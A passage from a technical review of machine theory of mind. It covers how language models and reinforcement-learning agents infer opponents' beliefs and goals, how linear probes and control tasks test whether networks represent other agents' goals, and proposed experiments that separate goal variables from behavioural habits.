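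Direct training on q worked very well when the model was told the opponent's type and settings. Without them, the error rose more than fourfold. Further training on examples that often omitted these details partly reversed the increase, improving predictions of ToM1 and ToM2 but worsening those of ToM0. For ToM2, the improved model still wasn't reliably better than a constant answer. The model had learned how a known type of opponent behaves much better than it had learned how to identify an opponent's type.

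GPT-5.4 showed the same gap in a different form. When it had the opponent's exact rules and kept track of the state itself, it computed q to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 decisions, so the recursion was not an obstacle. When it had only the history, asking it to state b before q lowered the error in q from 0.0636 to 0.0591, which could easily be chance. Given the true b, it chose the better action in 52 of 54 decisions, compared with 36 when it used its own estimate. Belief values from other matches didn't help, so the content of the belief mattered. But a very simple rule, looking in 0 if a hider expects you in 1, would be enough to use it.

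The histories contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted. The researchers trained a predictor on other games of this kind, and when given the same histories, it had an error in q of 0.0192. The predictor had the advantage of that training, so the comparison doesn't set a limit on what GPT-5.4 could learn to do.

Some errors came from choosing the wrong reply to a forecast. In one analysis, the untrained Qwen model stated which action it expected from the opponent and then which action was best for itself. As hider, it named the right reply to its own forecast in 959 of 1,000 decisions, but as seeker in only 394. Reinforcement learning fixed this kind of inconsistency in a later version, whose two statements agreed more than 99% of the time. However, its forecasts were worse than always predicting the same action, and it lost on average.

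Opponents that follow a simple reactive rule were much easier to beat. After another round of reinforcement learning, a Qwen model scored +38.3 as seeker and +33.4 as hider, winning 88% and 83% of rounds, against a program that repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss. Beating this program requires only a behavioural rule, and the model found one. Against ToM2, whose behaviour depends on what it expects its opponent to do, the same model scored +1.0 as seeker and +0.5 as hider, which is about chance level.

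Neither this experiment nor the prisoner's dilemma varies the other player's goal. The k-ToM programs always try to win, as the rules of the game specify. The failures here concern beliefs about the model's own next move, so they don't show how well a language model would infer a hidden goal from play.

### Predicting others and changing what they do

A player may also want to affect what someone else will do. In *Planning with Theory of Mind*, Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) argue that psychologists have paid too much attention to how people use theory of mind to predict others' actions and too little to how they use it to influence them. They think the same theory of mind serves both purposes, but that influence requires more of it because it needs a causal model, one that specifies what will happen to one thing if someone changes another.

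In their example, Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north lot that morning and believes it is still there, but it has moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north from the rule "he goes to the last place he saw the truck." But she wants to help him find the truck, and the rule isn't enough for that. Suppose Harold uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot. Seeing him use that door would let Grace predict perfectly that he will go to the south lot, but urging him to use it wouldn't help, because he would leave by the south door and turn north. Telling him to look out of the south window would work, because it would change his belief about where the truck is. If Grace also wants to keep the truck's location from a colleague, she might mention free T-shirts in the south lot, knowing that only Harold will want one,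 a plan she couldn't get from a record of his past lunches.

Ho and colleagues contrast this kind of planning with two methods that take less computation. A statistical model of which events usually follow which can make predictions but can't select actions, while a habit, learned because an action worked before, selects actions without predicting anything. They think people use all three and turn to theory of mind mainly in new situations.

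The prisoner's dilemma experiment partly supports Ho and colleagues. Extortion is clearly a form of influence, and agents trained by a standard model-free method reached mutual cooperation as reliably as the others. Ho and colleagues would probably class what these agents learned as a habit, although a network that processes the whole game so far before each move may compute something richer. The other agents used a sequence model to predict how the game would continue after each possible move, and favoured moves with higher predicted reward. That is planning with a predictive model, which Ho and colleagues consider unsuitable for choosing actions.

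The difference may lie in where the data come from. Grace only watches Harold, so she can't tell whether the door matters or is only correlated with something that does. A player that has tried a move many times and seen the response has in effect run the experiment. If Grace had urged Harold to use the south door on a few mornings, she would have learned from a purely statistical record that this doesn't work. So the argument applies more strongly to an observer network like ToMnet, which never acts, than to a player.

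Knowing another player's goal can be useful for more than predicting or influencing their actions. In the coin game, the partner's colour determined which coins were worth collecting, so an agent that knew the colour could benefit without predicting or changing any of the partner's moves. Helping someone often works this way, which may be why the goal model beat the action models so clearly in that game.

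The game with the green agents and the red adversary comes closest to showing agents influence another player through its beliefs. Oguntola and colleagues noticed that, in some episodes, green agents rewarded for predicting others' beliefs swapped between the landmarks, which could have kept the adversary uncertain, but they didn't measure its uncertainty. Hide-and-seek would allow a cleaner measurement. A skilled seeker could look in place 1 several times to build up an expectation in the hider and then exploit it, and the programs' beliefs would show whether this had worked. Xie and colleagues tested beliefs mostly on recorded games, in which the model's output could not affect the opponent.

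The T-shirts are the hardest case for the simpler methods because Grace has never used them to influence Harold. In these experiments, every player that learned to influence others did so against the kind of co-player it trained with, using moves it had tried many times.

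## Decoding other agents' goals from hidden activations

Sequeira and colleagues' kitchen agent had a module that reported a teammate's likely preferences, so anyone could check its inferences, even when they didn't improve the agent's play. Most game-playing networks have no such output, so researchers have to search the activations for another agent's goal, usually with a linear probe. They also choose the labels that the probe learns to predict, so a probe "for goals" finds whatever they have defined as a goal.

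### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a hidden layer has 128 units and the question is which of three landmarks another agent will end up at. For activations h, a linear probe gives landmark k the probability

p(k | h) = exp(w_k · h + b_k) / Σ exp(w_j · h + b_j), summed over all three landmarks j

Here w_k is a list of 128 weights and b_k is a constant, so the probe has 387 numbers to fit. The researchers fit them by minimising the log loss on some of the recorded episodes, then measure the probe's accuracy on the rest.

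An accuracy of 70% means little unless we know what a probe could score without the network's activations. If the other agent goes to the same one of three landmarks in 99% of episodes, a probe that ignores the activations and always predicts that landmark is right 99% of the time. Researchers can avoid this problem by balancing the data or by using the macro F1 score, which averages a score for each possible answer that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Always predicting the common landmark scores 0.995 for that landmark and 0 for the other two, which averages 0.33.

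Another useful comparison is to train the same kind of probe on the network's raw input. The input determines the activations, so if the probe does better on the activations, the network has put information about the goal into a more accessible form, though the comparison doesn't show why this happens.

### Random labels as a control

A probe is itself a trained model, and a large one may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. They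 define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large one is also nearly as good at memorising arbitrary labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. The choice of control can also change which layer seems to represent a property. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

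*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this check's assumption that random labels can't be in the activations and so must come from the probe. Its own probing method got 74% of the random tags right, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection seems partly right to me, because a random tag depends on the word, so a probe can learn it only if the activations identify the word. The control score therefore measures the network as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different score, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule gets a worse score, even if it ends up accurate.

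Agents moving about a plane have nothing quite like a vocabulary, so a control has to target some other regularity that a probe might exploit, often time within the episode. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses the same problem in language models that reason in steps, where whether a hidden state leads to the answer depends partly on its position in the reasoning. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a control that moves complete sequences of labels from one input to another. On a task about nested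 brackets, the control probes stayed at the 24% that position alone allows, while the real probes reached 100%.

Varying the size of a probe also helps show whether it reads an answer from the network or works it out itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports probes that predict the next moves of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it navigates. For the next single move, after the model had reasoned, a one-layer probe was right 51% of the time and a two-layer probe 66%, compared with 25% for guessing. If the probes were working out the route themselves, a four-layer probe should have been consistently better, but it was not. These probes predicted the model's own moves, but a probe for another agent's goal needs the same check, because a powerful probe given the map and the path could infer the goal even if the network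 does not.

### Three agents and three landmarks

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment that most directly addresses agents acting together. Three agents move about a plane with three landmarks. They share a reward that is highest when each landmark has an agent close to it and no agents collide, so they have to divide the landmarks among themselves without communicating. Each agent has a network with two hidden layers of 128 units. A separate network, used only in training, evaluates the agent's actions using the observations and actions of all three agents. During play, each agent has only its own observation.

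After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers recorded 4,000 more, each 25 steps long. They trained a separate probe for each step to predict which landmark another agent would be covering at the end of the episode.

Probes on the first hidden layer predicted the other agent's final landmark with 50% to 70% accuracy, where chance is 33%. Probes on the second layer were less accurate. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that this layer is closer to the choice of action and has dropped some of the information. Probes on the agent's raw input and on its output were close to chance. Accuracy from the hidden layers was above chance from the first step and rose during the episode. An extended version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), reports accuracy of 55% to 80%, averaged over four different splits of the data.

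These figures come from a modified version of the training that randomly reordered the agents in the observation each episode. In the unmodified version, the agents developed favourite landmarks. In one training run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the successful episodes, agent 1 took landmark 1 in 74%, and agent 2 took landmark 2 in 75%. Always guessing landmark 3 would therefore have predicted agent 3's choice almost perfectly, so the researchers discarded the probe scores from the unmodified version.

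They then placed one trained agent with two "Sheldon" agents, programs that each go straight to a fixed landmark, leaving only one landmark free. In the same run, the three trained agents together covered all the landmarks in 48% of episodes. With the Sheldon agents, success fell to 2–3% when the free landmark was the trained agent's least favourite. It rose to 65–78% when the free landmark was the agent's favourite, because the fixed programs are more reliable partners than trained agents.

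The results for the plain version suggest that agents go to their usual landmarks and rely on their partners to do the same. If agent 3 had been choosing its landmark by judging where the others were going, it could have moved to the free one. But the probe accuracies of 50% to 70% come from agents in the shuffled version and the collapse to 2% from agents in the plain version, so the two results describe different networks. The paper also reports no probe scores from the games with fixed partners. An agent's first layer may have encoded that landmarks 1 and 3 were taken, while the rest of the network still sent the agent to its usual landmark.

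The extended version compares several ways of training. The table shows how often the agents covered all three landmarks, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | With training partners | With fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.2% | 31.0% |
| Several networks for each agent | 60.8% | 29.5% |
| One network shared by all agents | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Shuffled order of agents | 43.0% | 40.4% |

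Shuffling almost removes the performance gap between games with familiar and unfamiliar partners, but it lowers performance with familiar ones. The agents can't assume that whoever is listed first will go to landmark 1, so they have some reason to look at what their partners are doing. The result fits a network that infers its partners' goals, but it would also fit one that avoids any landmark with someone near it.

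### Intention or position

Each observation has 14 numbers: the agent's own velocity and position, and the relative positions of the three landmarks and the two partners. It doesn't include the partners' velocities. The networks also have no memory, so an agent can't compare a partner's current position with its previous one.

A partner passing landmark 1 on the way to landmark 2 can be at the same spot as a partner about to stop there. If everything else is equal, the observing agent's observation and activations are the same in both cases, so the probe must give the same answer. Its output can depend only on where everyone is at that moment and on the observing agent's own movement. In this experiment, "intention" can therefore mean at most "where an agent in this position usually ends up", which is a behavioural rule.

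The 2022 version mentions the likeliest candidate. The probe may succeed at the first step by in effect assuming that every agent goes to the nearest landmark. This raises the question of why probes on the raw input did so badly, given that the positions are all there. The answer is in the arithmetic. To find out whether an agent at a is nearer to landmark l₁ than to l₂, one checks whether

2a · (l₂ − l₁) < |l₂|² − |l₁|²

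Finding the landmark nearest to an agent means comparing distances, which involves products of coordinates that a linear probe can't form. Suppose also that each layout is as common as the same layout rotated by half a turn. The rotation reverses the sign of every coordinate but doesn't change which landmark is nearest to each agent. A weight that raises the right answer's score in one layout therefore lowers it by the same amount in the rotated one, so the best linear probe ignores the coordinates.

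A probe on the raw input should therefore perform poorly for any fact about distances, and the hidden layer's advantage may show only that the layer computes something nonlinear. Even an untrained layer of this type would give a probe some nonlinear functions of the coordinates to combine. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one of the same size, or the probe with the rule "each agent goes to the nearest landmark", would show how much of the advantage comes from training. Matiisen and colleagues report neither comparison.

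Accuracy was also well below 100% at the last step of an episode, when the correct answer is the landmark the partner is already at and no prediction is needed. The 2022 version explains that an agent needs to know only whether its own landmark will be free, not which partner takes which of the others. If so, the first layer encodes whether the agent's own landmark will be free, and the probe can recover a partner's destination only to the extent that this information reveals it.

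A reviewer of the 2022 article called it "a very big claim" that hidden layers hold clear information about other agents' intentions, and objected to using the word "intention" for a landmark. In reply, Matiisen and colleagues added significance tests and defined an intention as a plan to cover a particular landmark, as distinct from a desire, which represents a goal. This distinction helps because all three agents have the same reward, and so the same goal, and differ only in which part of the task each ends up doing. The probe's label is narrower than an intention, since it records where the partner was when the episode ended, whether or not the partner had planned to go there.

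The result still has some value, because the networks were not trained to report their partners' destinations, yet some information about these became easier to decode. In the feeding task, Labash and colleagues similarly found that probes could decode whether the dominant agent saw the food. In both cases, a function of the current scene would be enough to explain the result.

### Where other cars are going

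*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem at a larger scale, using recorded traffic scenes. The researchers trained some driving networks to imitate human drivers and others by reinforcement learning. They then divided the area around the car into 64 squares and trained linear probes on the networks' activations to predict which square a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Because some networks receive one time step of input and others five, the researchers compared them by how much the probes' macro F1 score improved when they used a network's activations instead of its raw input.

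The activations did better than the raw input, and for the imitating network the improvement grew with training data up to about 10,000 scenes. Most of the gain came from easy cases such as vehicles going straight, and much less came from turning vehicles. With more training data, the advantage became concentrated on vehicles that would be close to the car a second later. Among nearby vehicles, though, the networks didn't reliably distinguish those approaching from those moving away.

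Jeon and colleagues then looked at the steps before collisions. In the imitating network, the probe's signal for the area around the car became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid a crash. The network trained by reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that the evidence is weak. Both kinds of network drove worse when the researchers removed all other vehicles, which should have made driving easier. The networks seem to use other traffic partly as a cue to something else, perhaps where the road goes.

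The probes decode future positions, which are predictions of behaviour. A driver's destination, or even a decision to change lanes, would be closer to a goal, but these are harder to label in recorded traffic. The researchers also altered the predicted positions inside the networks to see whether the car's own plan changed, which tests whether the networks use the predictions rather than whether a probe can read them.

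### Networks that only predict sequences

Observer networks are not trained to win a game, so their training puts less pressure on them to discard information about an agent. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) provides the clearest case of goals decoded from such a network. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues mainly aimed to develop a new reinforcement learning method, but they first trained a transformer on the behaviour of agents in a small grid and looked for the agents' goals in its hidden activations.

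The grid has 7 × 7 squares, including eight coloured squares and four walls placed at random in each episode. An agent must step on certain colours in a given order, and a wrong colour ends the episode. The colours come in four fixed pairs (0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7). Each pair is a subgoal, and every training task is a chain of three subgoals. The agents follow shortest paths. The transformer receives each agent's observations and actions. It learns to predict the next action and, with a small weight in the loss, the next observation. It never receives the task, the subgoals or any reward.

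Kobayashi and colleagues then trained linear probes to identify the agent's current subgoal from the transformer's activations at a single time step. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy was about 30%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four subgoals. From about the middle of the network onward, accuracy was about 50%. The probability the probes assigned to the correct subgoal also rose as the episode went on and evidence accumulated. The researchers take this to show that the network holds a belief about the agent's goal.

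In this case the decoded quantity can reasonably be called a goal. It differs between agents, the network has to infer it, and it refers to colours whose positions change between episodes, so a habit such as "goes left" could not produce it.

The figure of 50% needs a baseline, however, and the list of training tasks supplies one. The agents in the data never step on a wrong colour, so an agent that has just stepped on colour 0 must be heading for colour 1, and its subgoal is certain. In the 16 training tasks, moreover, only two pairs ever follow any given pair. An observer that remembers nothing except the last coloured square the agent stepped on would therefore be right every time on the way from the first square of a pair to the second, and half the time on the way to a new pair. Before the agent has reached any colour, it would be right a quarter of the time. If the tasks are equally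 common and the stretches between colours are equally long, that gives

(0.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 1) / 6 = 71%

This observer scores well above the probes' 50% without even using the agent's walking direction. The transformer therefore either loses some of the information the observer uses or keeps it where a linear probe on one time step can't decode it. Transformers can look back at earlier steps, so they don't need to copy everything into the latest one.

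The calculation also shows that the probe can't separate "it wants 0 and then 1" from "it last stepped on 0", because the two coincide for half of each episode. A sharper test would score the probe only on the steps before an agent reaches the first colour of a pair, when the evidence for its subgoal comes mainly from its route. The researchers later used the subgoals to steer the network, which tests more directly whether these are goal variables.

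Other decoding results from sequence predictors concern beliefs and traits. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers on symbols from small random processes with hidden states. With three hidden states, each belief an ideal observer could hold about the current state is a point in a triangle, and for some processes these points form a fractal. A linear map from the transformer's activations reproduced this pattern. The activations also carried information about the future beyond the next symbol, although the transformers were trained only to predict the next symbol. The decoded belief is an observer's belief about a state of the world, and the experiment involved no agent or goal. Neither did the later work by Ehrlich and colleagues with two automata.

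Adam Karvonen, also in 2024, trained a language model only to predict the next character in written records of chess games. Linear probes could then read the position of the pieces and distinguish strong players from weak ones. Unlike the position, which is a state of the world, skill is a trait of the player and affects which moves are likely. But every chess player has the goal of winning, so the probe couldn't have found differences in goals. Similarly, the clockwise and anticlockwise explorers that ToMnet separated didn't differ in their preferences.

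### Beliefs that training puts there

Some networks contain a readable model of a co-player because their designers trained them to have one. Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that estimate the hidden state of a game and what other players believe about it. They define the beliefs of player i at each level as

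B⁰(i) = p(S | H(i))

Bˡ(i) = p(Bˡ⁻¹(j) | H(i)), for another player j and l = 1, 2, …

S is the hidden state and H(i) is everything player i has seen and done. During training, an agent learns to predict the true state and, for the higher levels, what it would have believed if it had seen what the other player saw. For this, it is given the state and the other player's history after the fact.

The main test was a version of rock-paper-scissors in which two players walk around collecting rocks, papers and scissors, and each does best by collecting whatever beats the other's collection. The hidden state is how many of each item the players have collected. Agents with beliefs about this state earned more than agents of the same size without such beliefs, and agents that also modelled the opponent's beliefs earned still more.

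Moreno and colleagues also trained agents to predict the opponent's actions and observations at every step, and these did poorly. This counts against the idea that predicting behaviour in detail automatically yields a useful model of the other player, but the successful agents had a large advantage, since the researchers had chosen the few numbers that matter and supplied their true values. Some opponents in training had different goals, because they received extra reward for collecting a favourite item. The agents predicted what an opponent had collected, which is a tally of past behaviour and a state of the world, but they never had to predict its favourite item.

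A smaller game shows what a player gains by having beliefs about another player's beliefs. The first player faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. When this player listens, the tiger growls half the time, revealing its door. The second player hears whether the tiger growls but not from which door, and must predict whether the first will open a door or keep listening.

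Suppose the second player learns about the first player's belief from one random guess at a time, drawn from that belief. The guess is "left" half the time after a growl and half the time after silence, so one guess can't distinguish the two cases. With ten guesses, the difference is usually clear. After a growl, the first player is certain, so all ten guesses agree, and they are all "left" with probability 0.5. After silence, each guess is a coin toss, and all ten are "left" about once in a thousand times. In the experiments, agents trained on ten guesses solved the game and agents trained on one failed. The agents needed to know how certain the other player was, which is a feature of its belief and not its goal, since the first player always wants the prize.

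Two projects from 2026 show how much training an agent to model hidden information changes what a probe finds. In *SkyNet* (2026), agents play a card game, and linear probes predict the total of the opponent's face-down cards from an agent's activations. The probes are scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The score was negative for an ordinary agent. After training with additional prediction tasks about hidden information, the best representation reached 0.168. That is still low, and the hidden cards are again a state of the world rather than a goal.

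*ToM2Vec* (2026) trains a language-model agent to generate a fixed number of vectors that resemble its partner's hidden activations, without specifying what the agent should represent about the partner. According to the paper, a description in words tends to commit the agent to one estimate of what the partner is doing, while a vector can keep several possibilities open. The partner's activations may encode its goal, its beliefs, the wording of its last sentence or all of these, and the training rewards resemblance to the whole mixture. Researchers would still need a probe to find out which of these the agent has learned to reproduce.

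## Tests that separate a goal variable from a behavioural rule

A probe that seems to read an agent's favourite colour from an observer network may instead be detecting something correlated with the colour in the data, such as the side of the room where the agent usually ends up. An experimenter can check by building situations in which the two no longer occur together. The experimenter can also use these situations to test the observer's predictions and to specify in advance what an edit to its activations should do.

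### Rival predictors and the layouts that separate them

"The network represents goals" predicts nothing until someone specifies how a goal leads to an action, so the experimenter should write each hypothesis as a program that gives probabilities for the next step. Suppose an agent takes its best step nine times out of ten, and its past episodes clearly show that it prefers a red object to a blue one. The habit predictor from the corridor predicts more steps in the same direction, here left, and the tally predictor predicts more steps towards the object that the agent has approached most. A shortest-path predictor predicts the route to that same object with the fewest squares. A goal-and-planner predictor predicts the route that takes the least time, given how floors, walls and doors work.

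In the ordinary layout, red lies on the left and blue on the right, with nothing in the way. The second layout swaps the objects. The third puts red back on the left, behind a wall that the agent can only get round by starting to the right. The fourth changes the dynamics by covering the straight path to red with ice, so only one step in four succeeds. That path is four squares long but takes 16 steps on average, while a dry detour that starts to the right is eight squares long and takes eight steps. The table gives each predictor's forecast of the first step.

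| Layout | Habit | Tally | Shortest path | Goal and planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | left | left | left | left |
| Objects swapped | left | right | right | right |
| Wall in the way | left | left | right | right |
| Ice on the straight path | left | left | left | right |

If the agent wants red and plans well, a predictor that assigns probability 0.9 to the right direction has an expected log loss of 0.33 nats, and one that assigns 0.9 to the wrong direction has a loss of 2.08. Averaged over the four layouts, the loss is 1.64 for habit, 1.20 for the tally, 0.76 for the shortest path and 0.33 for the goal and planner. But if the test set resembles typical training data, with 95% ordinary layouts and 5% swapped ones, the habit predictor scores 0.41 against 0.33 for the goal and planner, a gap that could easily be hidden by a network's other errors.

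The shortest-path predictor has a goal variable, since it picks an object and routes to it wherever it is, so it fails on the ice because of its planning. An observer network that fails there may have the same problem or may have had no chance to learn what ice does. The experimenter should first let the network watch other agents cross ice in other mazes, much as the apes in the goggles test learned about the barrier before they saw anyone stand behind it.

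Agents that want red and agents that want blue should each meet red on the left and on the right equally often, so that half of the agents walking left want red. Some places, like the dead-end passage, should require the same steps whatever the agent wants, to test whether the observer still tells the two kinds of agent apart once they leave.

The test should include some agents that act from habit. An observer that expects every agent to follow its object after a swap has learned about the population it trained on and isn't judging the individual. Suppose a quarter of the agents habitually go left, a quarter habitually go right, a quarter want red and a quarter want blue, and all of them step the wrong way 10% of the time. The observer sees one step from each of two past episodes. If red was on the left both times and the agent went left both times, the chance that it has a habit is still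 50%. If red switched sides between the episodes and the agent went left both times, the chance is 82%.

### Agents and devices

Experimenters know whether they gave a hand-written agent a goal or a habit, but they have to infer from behaviour which one better describes a person, animal or trained network. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this inference into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*.

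They call a system a device if one describes it by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent if one describes it by what it tries to achieve. In their grid world a triangle moves among four balloons. A device reacts to what lies in the square ahead (six possibilities) and to its own last move (four), which makes 24 contexts. With four actions for each context, there are 4²⁴ different devices, or about 280 trillion. An agent wants one of the four balloons and usually takes a best step towards it. If y is the sequence of actions and x the sequence of inputs, and the two descriptions start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

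P(agent | y, x) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

M_g is the probability of the actions averaged over the four goals and all error rates, and M_d is their probability averaged over the devices, which may also make errors.

The averaging penalises a description that could have fitted almost anything. If the triangle has been in a single context n times and always acted alike, their formula for devices gives the sequence a probability of

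6 / ((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3))

If an agent takes T steps, each the only best step towards one of the balloons, the agent description gives those steps a probability of at least 1 / (4(T + 1)). Ten steps in one context have a probability of 1/286 under the device description and at least 1/44 under the agent description, so the odds are at least 6.5 to 1 in favour of an agent. For twenty steps, ten in each of two contexts, the probabilities are 1/81,796 and at least 1/84, and the odds rise to at least about 970 to 1. Goals are a more compact way to predict behaviour because one goal predicts the actions in every context, while the device description has to learn an action for each context separately.

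Orseau and colleagues tried the method on several trajectories. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 for an agent. The odds also favoured an agent, at about 100,000 to 1, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because hardly any device would have got there at all. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one for a device. A hundred random steps fitted neither description well, but a device was more likely, with a probability of 0.92.

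In one test, a triangle sets off for one balloon and then turns to another. The log probability of its path was −64.5 under the device description and −92.1 under an agent description with a fixed goal, so the device description fit much better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change its goal now and then, its log probability rose to −30.3, and the agent description fit better by an even larger margin. The result therefore depends on which agents and devices are compared. If the devices include every possible program, as the candidates in the prediction contests did in principle, some of them contain a planner and a goal, and the two descriptions can then differ in length by at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing programs for computing time to restore the contrast between agents and devices.

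The same formula could be applied to an observer network. The experimenter would have the network predict a whole trajectory, step by step, then use the formula to judge whether the predicted walker is an agent or a device. The result would describe the network's predictions but not how it computes them. Orseau and colleagues illustrate this difference with the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. It reacts to the board without searching ahead, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of its play than a list of its weights.

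### Probing where the actions reverse

Probes can fail in the same way as predictors. Suppose that agents always walk to the object they want, that red is on the left in 95% of the probe's training episodes, and that the observer's activations encode only the direction the agent went. The probe learns that left means red. It identifies the preferred colour correctly in 95% of new episodes of the same kind, which looks like excellent evidence of a goal variable. Its accuracy falls to 50% when red is equally often on either side, and to 5% when red is on the right in 95% of episodes. A probe that reads the colour itself would score about 100% on all three sets.

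The reversed layouts therefore matter most, but a test set made from a random tenth of the episodes will not include them. The probe baselines described earlier don't cover this case either, because the activations do contain the direction and a probe decodes it accurately.

A score of 5% shows what the probe learned, but the network may hold more. If the activations contain both direction and colour, a probe trained on the lopsided episodes can do well using direction alone. The experimenter should then train a new probe on balanced layouts and test it in mazes with other walls. If it succeeds, the activations already contained the colour. If it fails, the network may still hold the information needed to work out the goal. For example, one unit might record that the agent went left and another that red was on the left. The agent wants red if both statements are true or both are false. No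 linear probe can get all four combinations right, though a probe with one hidden layer can. In that case the network could compute the goal but hasn't done so at this layer, so the layer doesn't yet contain a goal variable.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, make a more general complaint about probes. If several different descriptions of a situation are all decodable from a network's activations, an ordinary probe cannot show which of them the network relies on. Their alternative, the inductive-bias probe, looks at how a network learns. They train it further on a small set of examples whose answers depend only on some postulated state, then look at how it extends the pattern to new inputs. They repeat this with many sets of made-up answers and measure two things:

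respecting state = P(same answer | two inputs in the same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | two inputs in different states)

For an observer network, the state would be the agent's preferred colour. The experimenter would assign 0 or 1 to each colour at random, train the observer to give these answers for a few agents, and check whether other agents with the same preference get the same answer in other mazes. An observer that sorts agents by the direction they move would give the same answer to agents moving the same way, even if they preferred different colours. It could make this error even if it predicted their steps well.

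Vafa and colleagues showed that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the expected state. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). When they trained it further on simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, it didn't generalise as a model using those variables would. They also trained it to output the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its outputs. The search produced a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, but it produced Newton's law every time for a comparison model that was given the true state.

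Vafa and colleagues trained networks on records of moves in the board game Othello, and all of them predicted legal moves about 90% of the time. On their two measures, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for respecting the board position and 0.62 for distinguishing positions. A transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one type of network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

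An observer trained only on next steps may also treat two agents with different goals the same until their routes split. It makes sense to run the inductive-bias test both where the routes split and well before that point.

One weakness of the method is that further training changes the network. A poor score may mean that the state is present but another feature is easier to learn from. Not every network scores poorly, though. On a simple task in which something moves along a line of five positions, an older kind of recurrent network scored 0.78 and 0.92, while the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68.

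### Changing one agent's preference

The last part of the test changes the suspected goal variable and looks at the predictions. In a network like ToMnet, it is almost useless to do this by replacing the character embedding of an agent that prefers red with that of an agent that prefers blue. ToMnet computes the embedding only from an agent's past episodes, so replacing all of it has the same effect as showing the network the other agent's past. The predictions will then fit the other agent exactly as well as the network's usual predictions for that agent, whether the embedding contains a goal, a tally or a list of habits.

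The experimenter has to replace only the part of the embedding that supposedly holds the preference. Suppose agent A prefers red and sees one square in each direction, while agent B prefers blue and sees four. If the experimenter copies only B's preference into A's embedding, the observer network should predict the behaviour of an agent that wants blue and sees one square. Neither A nor B behaves like that, so the network can't succeed by reproducing its predictions for either of them. The embedding that Rabinowitz and colleagues obtained with the information bottleneck seems well suited to this test because field of view and preferred object occupied different dimensions.

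The correct answer for each maze comes from a planner with blue as its goal and A's field of view. In some mazes, however, the best first step is the same for red and blue. If the best first step to each object were equally likely to be in any of four directions, independently of the other, an edit with no effect would still match this planner in 25% of mazes. The score should therefore count only mazes where the old and new goals lead to different first steps. These should include mazes with swapped objects, walls and ice, because the rival predictors also differ there. If the edited quantity is a habit, the predicted walker will go B's usual way wherever the blue object is. If it is a tally without a planner, the walker will head for blue and run into the wall.

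If ToMnet represents a goal as a variable, a single edit to that variable should change all three of its predictions (the next action, the objects consumed and the squares visited) to match the new goal, whereas separate rules for each prediction would need separate edits.

Researchers usually compare an edit with a random change of equal size, to rule out that any disturbance would have had the same effect. This control is weaker than it sounds because a random change mostly misses the directions that the network uses. On average, only 1/8 of its squared length lies along any given direction in an 8-dimensional space, and only 1/128 in a 128-dimensional space. Two further controls would be more demanding. Replacing the preference with one taken from another agent that also prefers red should leave the predictions unchanged. An equally large edit to the field of view should change what the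 predicted agent notices but not which object it heads for once it has seen both.

### Interventions on beliefs in language models

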